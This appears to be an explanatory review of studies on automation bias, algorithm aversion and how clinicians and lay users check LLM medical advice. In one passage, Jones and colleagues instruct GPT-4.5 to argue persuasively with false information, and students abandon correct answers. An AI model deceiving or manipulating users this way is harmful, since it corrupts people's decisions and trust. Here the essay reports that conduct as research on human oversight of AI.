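Unlike older decision support tools, chatbots argue for their answers in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references.

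The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other half received recommendations with no deliberate errors. For each case, a physician listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

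The physicians who saw planted errors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians who saw errors also chose the right diagnosis less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages understate the effect of each error because they cover all six cases, and only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference in the other three averages 28 points, and the physicians still found the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. Using ChatGPT was also optional. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it, so the effect on those who actually read a wrong recommendation was probably larger.

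But the 28-point gap may include both harm from wrong advice and the benefit of correct advice. On the cases where the other group got wrong advice, the control group got correct advice, which may have raised its scores. Suppose physicians without AI would have scored 75% on those cases. Correct advice would then have raised scores by 10 points, to about 85%, and wrong advice would have lowered them by 18, to about 57%. If physicians would have scored only 57% unaided, the wrong advice did no harm beyond failing to help. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

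Other studies had an unaided baseline, and wrong advice pushed people below it, as in Goddard and colleagues' pooled result. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice left accuracy significantly below the unaided level. Some of the 28 points is therefore very likely real harm.

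Automation bias remained a large problem in the trial even after 20 hours of training. Training may still have helped, since every participant had it and untrained physicians might have done worse. The errors were also unusually frequent, appearing in half of the cases. A physician who notices one error may distrust the rest of the advice, whereas people using a product that is right 95% of the time have little reason to stay alert.

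### Accountability, explanations and warnings

According to *Check the box!*, making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias in one flight simulation. In another, participants did better when researchers had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system. Two-person crews were just as prone to the bias as people flying alone. A hospital that asks two doctors to approve an AI recommendation may therefore gain less than it expects, particularly if both read the recommendation before assessing the case themselves.

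Many designers hope that if an AI system explains its answer, a doctor will notice when the reasoning is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). They gave 457 US clinicians short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that leaned toward pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The explanations were heatmaps that marked the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on, so a biased model's heatmap pointed to areas that had nothing to do with the disease.

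| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The 11-point loss is measured against unaided clinicians, so all of it is harm rather than missed benefit.

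Other forms of explanation have not done much better than heatmaps. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered once before seeing a model's response, again after seeing it, and a third time after also seeing the model's reasoning. When the response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not fix this. Explanations also add little when the AI is right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

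Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests why. An explanation helps a checker only if it makes checking easier, and a plausible argument mostly gives the doctor more to read. For example, the model that failed to pool the three CPR trials could have given a plausible explanation, which would have misled any doctor who did not think of pooling them. Quoting the exact sentence or table behind each claim is more useful because the doctor can compare the two in a minute, but it doesn't help the doctor find omissions.

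Warning professionals about doubtful cases may work better than giving them an explanation for every case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating averaged from three other models, with a colored traffic light. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

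The result is promising, but the interval is wide. The second trial used a newer model and had no group with error-free advice, so we can't conclude that the warnings repair about half of the 14-point loss in the earlier trial. The design of Qazi and colleagues also cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light seems more likely to have caused the improvement, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case. Errors that researchers plant in one model's answer may also be easier for other models to spot than errors that all the models tend to make.

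### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A doctor who reads the AI's answer first may anchor on it, so that their own judgement stays too close to the AI's. The obvious remedy is for the doctor to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders among 70 US physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine.

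The physicians used a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 physicians saw its analysis of a case before giving their own. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using conventional resources such as UpToDate or Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and kept or revised those answers. In both groups, the system could then compare its analysis with the physician's, marking points of agreement and criticizing each diagnosis.

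Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians went first. Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favor of the physician going first to 7.6 in favor of the AI), and the trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

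This does not mean that letting the AI go first protects against automation bias. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, so whichever order made physicians follow the AI more closely would tend to produce better scores. The same deference would lower their scores when the AI was wrong, but the trial had too few AI errors to measure this well.

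Among the 146 cases in which physicians answered first, the score for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 and rose in 52 after they saw the AI's response. The 75% baseline came from these physicians' first answers, so some of the improvement may come from having a second look at the case.

The AI also anchored on the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answer but evidently did not always do so. If a physician describes a case and adds "I think it's pneumonia", the AI's agreement is weaker evidence for that diagnosis than it seems.

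Both kinds of anchoring have the same remedy, which is for the professional and the advisor to answer before seeing each other's answers. The woman's surgeon could write down a recommendation, ask the advisor without mentioning it, and then compare the two. This takes an extra minute or two, and the surgeon could then look more closely at cases where the answers differ. Everett and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and it still needs a trial with planted errors.

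### When the AI checks the clinician

Another arrangement reverses the roles, with the clinician making the decision and the AI checking it for mistakes. The clinician therefore has to think before there is any advice to follow. The best evidence comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see clinical officers, who have about three years of medical training.

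Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. After each important field, it shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged. Clinicians had to request feedback from an earlier version, which they used in only about 60% of visits.

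*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics to clinicians with and without AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The reviewers' ratings imply diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employs several of the researchers.

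The reviewers often disagreed about whether a note contained a diagnostic error (Fleiss' kappa 0.23), so the absolute error rates are unreliable. The comparison between groups is less affected, because the reviewers did not know which group a note came from and had no reason to judge one group more harshly.

The software alone achieved much less. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could be chance, and clinicians who saw the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed enthusiastic clinicians as coaches, and told each clinician how often they left alerts unresolved compared with colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the comparison group.

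Under this arrangement, the clinician has already made a decision and is less likely to simply copy the AI's, but a green light can still produce an error of omission. The reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's last verdict on the diagnosis was green, or would have been. For treatment, the figure was 33.6%. The error rates for red were higher, at 46.2% for diagnosis and 68.1% for treatment, so the colors were informative, but a clinician who reads green as "correct" will be wrong quite often.

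### The randomized trial

The notes improved, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did too in a randomized trial of nearly the same tool at 16 Penda clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Callers who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of family physicians judged the reported events.

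Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference slightly against the AI. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which leans toward the tool because it is below 1.

The likely explanation is that the trial assigned clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians ended up unevenly spread across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where more patients saw a clinician with the tool, the AI group will look worse even if the tool helps everywhere.

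| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both together | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

At each clinic, the AI reduces failures by a fifth, but in the totals it seems to increase them by a third, because three-quarters of the AI patients went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The real trial's main analysis adjusted for differences between clinics and between individual clinicians, which reduces this distortion. In that trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favored the tool, though each was very imprecise.

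The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it does not show that the tool works. The interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, so a modest benefit is quite possible but a large one is unlikely. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that comments on notes.

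### Better notes without better outcomes

The process of care did improve in the trial. In the 2,000 visits the expert panel reviewed, clinicians with the tool had better odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and an appropriate treatment plan (1.71). Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the AI cost 4 cents. But the researchers found no improvement in several decisions, including correct antibiotic use for patients with fever, treatment of high blood pressure, and recognition of malnutrition in children.

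The trial may have found no improvement in outcomes because most mistakes in primary care do little damage within two weeks. The first Penda study implies about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors per 100 visits. If one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent about three failures per 1,000 patients, but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten. It could therefore have missed a worthwhile benefit. Harm from untreated high blood pressure would also take years to appear.

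Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The panel judged 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it examined to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and only 42 (4%) to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully and 57.3% partly. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the alert was unjustified in 716 cases, nearly all of which must have involved advice that was acceptable or at worst neutral.

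Automation bias was therefore a minor problem here compared with its opposite, algorithm aversion, which is a tendency to override algorithms even when people know the algorithms are more accurate. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject find this aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. These clinicians had a high false rejection rate in the final-error formula, so a remedy that only made them more suspicious would have made things worse.

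The third possibility is that the notes improved more than the care did. AI Consult comments on the written record, clinicians can copy its suggestions into the record, and reviewers then grade the record. A clinician who follows a prompt to document a symptom will get a better grade whether or not the patient benefits.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Nigeria that was designed so that it could detect this. At two clinics in Kano, community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. They then received feedback from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A physician separately examined and treated the same patient, so the AI never affected anyone's care. The physician later rated the two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria,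 urinary infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

The health workers said the AI's feedback helped them give better care in 95% of visits and reported an AI error in only 0.5%. They changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the feedback reduced that share by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. Slightly fewer plans lacked a needed medication, but tests with no clinical use rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

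Academic physicians who read only the notes rated the AI much more favorably than the physicians who had examined the patients. The comparison covered 59 patients, chosen mainly because the examining physicians' ratings were extreme or had changed a lot. The academics found errors in 63% of the original plans and a rate about 16 percentage points lower in the revised ones. The examining physicians saw a drop of about 4 points, which was not statistically significant. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with high blood pressure, for whom the academics put more value on the extra treatment the AI suggested. The academics may have been right, since they had more training, but they could not know what the health worker had failed to ask or write down. The process results in both Penda studies also relied on reviewers who saw only the notes.

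The laboratory results, which do not depend on anyone's opinion of a note, support the skeptical reading. After the AI's feedback, health workers ordered 27 more anemia tests and 15 more urinary infection tests, and one of each was positive. They dropped malaria tests for 31 patients, one of whom had malaria. The model had advised that patient's health worker to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the health worker removed the test and left the malaria drugs in the plan.

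The study also measured how well health workers filtered the AI's advice. The AI suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear direction. The health workers had been trained to treat the feedback as fallible and adopt only what they agreed with. The published averages imply that they rejected about 66% of the suggestions that moved away from the physician's plan and 63% of those that moved toward it. Because these rates are nearly equal, checking suggestions this way would help only if the health workers' own plans were about as reliable as the AI's suggestions.

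These figures treat the physician's plan as correct, but it was often wrong. The physicians failed to order a test for most of the patients who turned out to have anemia or a urinary infection. Another language model, GPT-5, classified the suggestions and may have misjudged some. The low ratio is still striking because the health workers had just examined the patients and the model had not. It suggests that putting a person between the AI and the patient does not by itself filter the AI's suggestions very well.

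### Loss of skill

A professional who relies on an advisor for years may become worse at checking it. The clearest measurement comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on the screen as the doctor moves the camera. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), studied colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centers in Poland began using it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

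The difference of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and the later patients may have differed or the doctors may have been busier. Spotting polyps is also very different from weighing evidence about back surgery, because it depends on constant visual attention, which could lapse within weeks if doctors usually rely on a machine to look.

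At Penda, clinicians with AI Consult seemed to learn from it. The share of their visits in which the tool's first verdict on some part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while the other group's stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool trained clinicians to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may have learned better medicine or only how to write notes that the tool wouldn't mark red, and the researchers measured this while the tool was still running. To find out whether a skill has survived, a hospital has to test how its doctors perform with the AI switched off, as the Polish study did.

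## Whether lay users can detect confident errors, and what helps them

A woman with a slipped disc lacks the training and experience with past patients that a surgeon could use to check an AI advisor's answer. If the advisor confidently tells her that she needs an operation, she has to judge the advice mostly by how it reads. People are poor at spotting errors this way, and most of the aids researchers have tried make users warier of all advice without making them much better at identifying the bad advice.

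### Trust in inaccurate answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, collected 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors reply. GPT-3, an early language model, also answered them. Four physicians rated 56% of GPT-3's answers high in accuracy and 44% low. The low group included doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. NEJM AI published the study in 2025.

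About 300 people took part in three experiments, roughly 100 in each. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than chance, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. In the second, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing their source.

| | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI |
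|---|---|---|---|
| Share called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. The small differences between the two could be due to chance.

However, the doctors' answers were a weak comparison. They were short forum posts that participants found harder to understand than the AI's answers, and one largely repeated the patient's question and told her to see a specialist. Six other physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them, and found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors and the AI. The study is therefore good evidence that inaccurate answers can convince people, but weak evidence that people would choose them over a careful doctor's. The participants were also imagining someone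 else's problem, and may have read less closely than a worried patient would.

### What a non-expert can go on

A user without expertise can notice an answer's fluency, length, confident tone, use of citations, consistency, and fit with what she already thinks. Consistency and fit with what she knows first-hand both track accuracy to some extent. The other cues are weak guides, except for length, which is no guide.

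Lay users can't judge an answer's accuracy by its fluency, because language models write wrong answers as smoothly as right ones. Participants in a study by Shekar and colleagues rated their understanding of inaccurate AI answers at 4.48 out of 5, and of accurate ones at 4.58.

The best evidence on length and tone comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 301 people read a model's answers to difficult exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance. People who read the standard explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60, so most of the information in the models' probabilities did not reach them.

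Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling whether it was. Their average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of confidence. This matters for evidence advisors because their answers tend to be long.

A confident tone is informative only if the system sounds less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Developers can make systems do this, as the experiments on uncertainty below show, but users can't assume they have.

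Contradictions are more useful. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues tested 308 people and found that they relied less on wrong answers when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions between repeated answers to the same question are also a warning sign, but they won't appear if the system makes the same mistake every time.

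Checking advice against prior beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had chatbots argue for true or false answers to reasoning questions. The chatbots were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if people were already very confident in their own answers. The woman with the slipped disc can reliably judge whether the advice describes her symptoms and her job correctly, but her opinion on whether surgery is better than waiting may come from what happened to a neighbor.

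### Where the Oxford trial lost information

Rating an answer is easier than getting one, because to get one a user first has to describe the problem. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports a randomized trial of the whole exchange. Its 1,298 UK participants each received one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

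When given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one. People using a model chose the correct course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, so in the rest the user had no good advice to accept or reject. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important information. The user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two users sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other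 was told to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss was larger. Even when a relevant condition had come up in the conversation, about half of users did not include one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

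The first loss may be the easier one to reduce. Doctors are trained to ask for what patients leave out, and much of their success comes from doing so. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors reached the eventual diagnosis for 66 from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that also asks for missing details before it answers. In a blinded, randomized comparison, participants rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. These ratings do not measure accuracy, and Shekar and colleagues' results are a good reason not to treat them as evidence of it.

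The Oxford researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge and more often prompt users for details, so the first loss may well be smaller today. The second loss depends more on people, so there is less reason to expect it to shrink. A trial in China could help settle this. According to its registry entry, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, the trial enrolled 6,360 people and finished in July 2025. Veeva's copy of the entry describes a comparison between DeepSeek and an ordinary search engine. No results seem to have appeared yet.

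### How many errors people catch

Jones and colleagues used a more recent model, GPT-4.5, and instructed it to argue as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with the chatbot. In the last conversation, the chatbot argued against the student's original answer, whether it was right or wrong. Students gave up a right answer 82% of the time and a wrong one 76% of the time. Their average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

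These results, like those of the other experiments, can be restated as detection and false rejection rates. The table counts every way of setting advice aside as a rejection.

| Experiment | What counts as rejecting the advice | Detection rate (*d*) | False rejection rate (*f*) | *d*/*f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues | Calling an AI answer invalid | 13% | 5% | 2.6 |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Choosing a different answer from the model's | 22% | 14% | 1.5 |
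| Bean and colleagues | Leaving out a condition that the model suggested | 44% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Jones and colleagues | Keeping one's own answer | 18% | 24% | 0.8 |

These figures are rough. The rates for Steyvers and colleagues and for Bean and colleagues are calculated from published averages, and those for Bean and colleagues also assume that users listed only conditions the model had mentioned. Jones and colleagues chose the question on which each student was least confident, and a chatbot told to mislead is a harder test than one that makes honest mistakes. Still, all the ratios are low. In the earlier example, where the advisor is wrong 5% of the time and the fallback 40% of the time, a check helps only if its ratio is above 12.7.

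In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, participants overruled the model on 18% of the questions. They were slightly better than chance at picking out the questions it had answered wrongly. The model was right on 39% of the questions where they overruled it, compared with about half overall. But the participants' own answers to those questions were right only 33% of the time, so overruling the model made the results worse.

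Jones and colleagues found that people get better at judging a chatbot's advice with practice if someone tells them after each conversation whether the advice was right. With this feedback, people followed a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

Patients rarely get such feedback. If the woman has the operation and her pain goes away, she won't know whether it would have gone away without surgery. She could use an evidence advisor for years, be pleased with it, and learn almost nothing about how often it is right.

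### Uncertainty in words and numbers

If people can't infer a model's uncertainty, the developer can have the model state it. Steyvers and colleagues gave participants explanations in which the model was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", and participants' confidence followed the wording. They then estimated that if the wording always matched the model's internal probability, people's confidence would be better calibrated and they would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

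Participants' final answers did not become more accurate because they still lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. The woman is in a better position if she can take a doubtful answer to her surgeon. The estimate is also limited because the researchers selected existing responses in which the wording happened to match, rather than showing matched explanations to a new group of people.

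*"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024) gives more direct support. In its experiment, 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. Some of the AI's wrong answers came with first-person or impersonal expressions of doubt, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which compares experiments of this kind. First-person wording such as "I'm not sure, but" made people agree with the system less often and answer more accurately, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Since accuracy rose overall, the errors they avoided must have outnumbered any good advice they rejected. Impersonal wording such as "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

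Numbers are more precise than words, but few studies seem to have tested numerical confidence with lay users of evidence advisors. In an experiment on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that showing a model's confidence for each case helped people adjust their trust but did not improve their decisions. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern with words. The more encouraging result for accuracy ratings and traffic lights, described earlier, comes from physicians, who know enough to act on a warning.

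Colored highlighting can make people distrust good information. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, including how often adults need vaccines. Highlighting passages by the model's confidence reduced trust in the answers, and reduced it more when people saw only low-confidence highlights than when they saw both high and low. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the model's confidence is high or low, but they can't establish this for high confidence because no group saw only high-confidence highlights. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, so it can't show whether highlighting helps people catch errors.

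A standing disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes" is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help users decide which one to doubt. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people advice on law school admission questions and on estimating quantities in images. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and advice that left out the final answer. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people also relied less on correct advice. More specific warnings about health might do better. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) describes an experiment that compares ways of communicating the risks in five common health tasks. It measures people's trust and their confidence in deciding when to rely on AI, neither of which shows whether they can catch a mistake.

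### Citations and quoted passages

Citations let a user check an answer, but people rarely check them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, and some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and moving the mouse over a citation to see the web address was enough to count as checking.

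Citations still raised trust, and one raised it about as much as five. Random citations raised it less than relevant ones, and people who had looked at the random citations trusted the answer no more than an answer with no citations. So a glance at the address is enough to reveal a link to an unrelated page, but not to reveal that the system has misread a real and relevant paper, which is the more common fault in current evidence advisors.

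Li and Aral also found that references raised trust by the same amount whether or not they were valid. The effect varied by topic and was not significant for the questions on vaccines and health care. Participants may have been more careful about health, or the samples for individual questions may have been too small to show an effect.

Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment is more favorable to citations. People relied less on wrong answers when the system provided sources, but explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. The participants were trying to answer factual questions correctly, so they had a reason to open the sources. Ding and colleagues asked people only how much they trusted each answer, which gave them little reason to check. Someone facing surgery has a strong reason to check the sources but may find them much harder to read.

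Readers who can understand the sources may still be misled. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a test in which 46 physicians used a tool that cited passages from its sources. The tool's answers or citations were wrong for some questions, and the researchers did not warn the physicians. As the title indicates, the tool made the physicians more accurate but led them to rely on it when they should not have.

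Quoting the relevant passage next to each claim saves the user from having to find it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a study in which 80 people judged whether factual claims were true, some after reading passages retrieved by a search system and others after reading a language model's explanation. The two groups were about equally accurate, and explanations were quicker to use, but people who read explanations tended to follow them even when they were wrong. People who judged a claim wrongly were still fairly confident in their judgement, and more so after reading passages than after reading explanations alone.

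For treatment advice, a quoted passage is most useful for catching exaggeration. If the advisor states that surgery "works" and the quoted abstract reports less leg pain at six weeks, even a reader with no training can see that the claim is broader than the finding. Neither she nor a doctor can tell from the quote what the advisor left out.

### Deciding first and seeing both sides

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. One group had to choose before seeing the suggestion, another had to wait for it, and a third saw it only on request. The researchers call these designs cognitive forcing. Taken together, they reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation right away, but did not eliminate it. People liked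 the most effective designs least, so companies competing for users are unlikely to adopt them. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped others. Jones and colleagues found that the same kind of people were best at resisting a persuasive chatbot.

Jones and colleagues' experiments also suggest a limit to this method. Participants answered every question and stated their confidence before the chatbot said anything, yet most changed their minds when it argued for a wrong answer. An initial answer offers little protection if it was close to a guess. In the first experiment, people were harder to persuade the more confident they had been, which protects wrong answers as well as right ones.

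Before asking for advice, the woman could write down how bad her pain is, how long she could wait, and how much an operation frightens her, even though she has no informed view on the surgical trials. She could then notice if the advice had changed her priorities instead of informing her about her options. Researchers do not appear to have tested this use of a decide-first prompt.

An advisor can also present the best case for each side. In the 2023 experiment on factual claims, one group read a model's arguments for and against each claim. This made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they gained less from right ones, and overall they did no better than people who had only the retrieved passages. If both arguments are equally well written, a reader without expertise has little basis for choosing between them.

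Contrasting answers may work better for treatment decisions than for true-or-false claims, because often neither treatment option is wrong. If an advisor sets out the case for surgery and the case for waiting, a patient can judge which outcomes matter more to her. But the advisor could also mislead her by making the two options look evenly matched when the trials clearly favor one.

### Users with no doctor to ask

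Distrusting right advice can do as much damage as trusting wrong advice, particularly to people who have nowhere better to turn. *More than Decision Support* (2026) describes a diary study of patients in China who used language models before, during and after seeing a doctor, including one who used a model to compare three surgical options. Where consultations are short and doctors are scarce, telling patients to ask a doctor may leave them with no explanation at all.

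The same skepticism can help one person and harm another, depending on whom they consult after rejecting an AI advisor's advice. Suppose the advisor is wrong 10% of the time, and two people each reject its wrong advice 22% of the time and its right advice 14% of the time, the rates implied by Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. When the first person rejects advice, they consult a specialist who is wrong 5% of the time. The second relies on friends who are wrong 60% of the time. Under the formula for the final error rate, the first person makes the wrong decision in 8.5% of cases and the second in 16.7%, compared with 10% for someone who always follows the advisor.

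The Oxford trial supports this concern. Users dropped relevant conditions that the models had suggested more often than the models failed to suggest them. Given the full scenario, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 64.7% of the time, well above the rate for any group of participants. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was, so more distrust of warnings to seek care would probably have made their choices worse.

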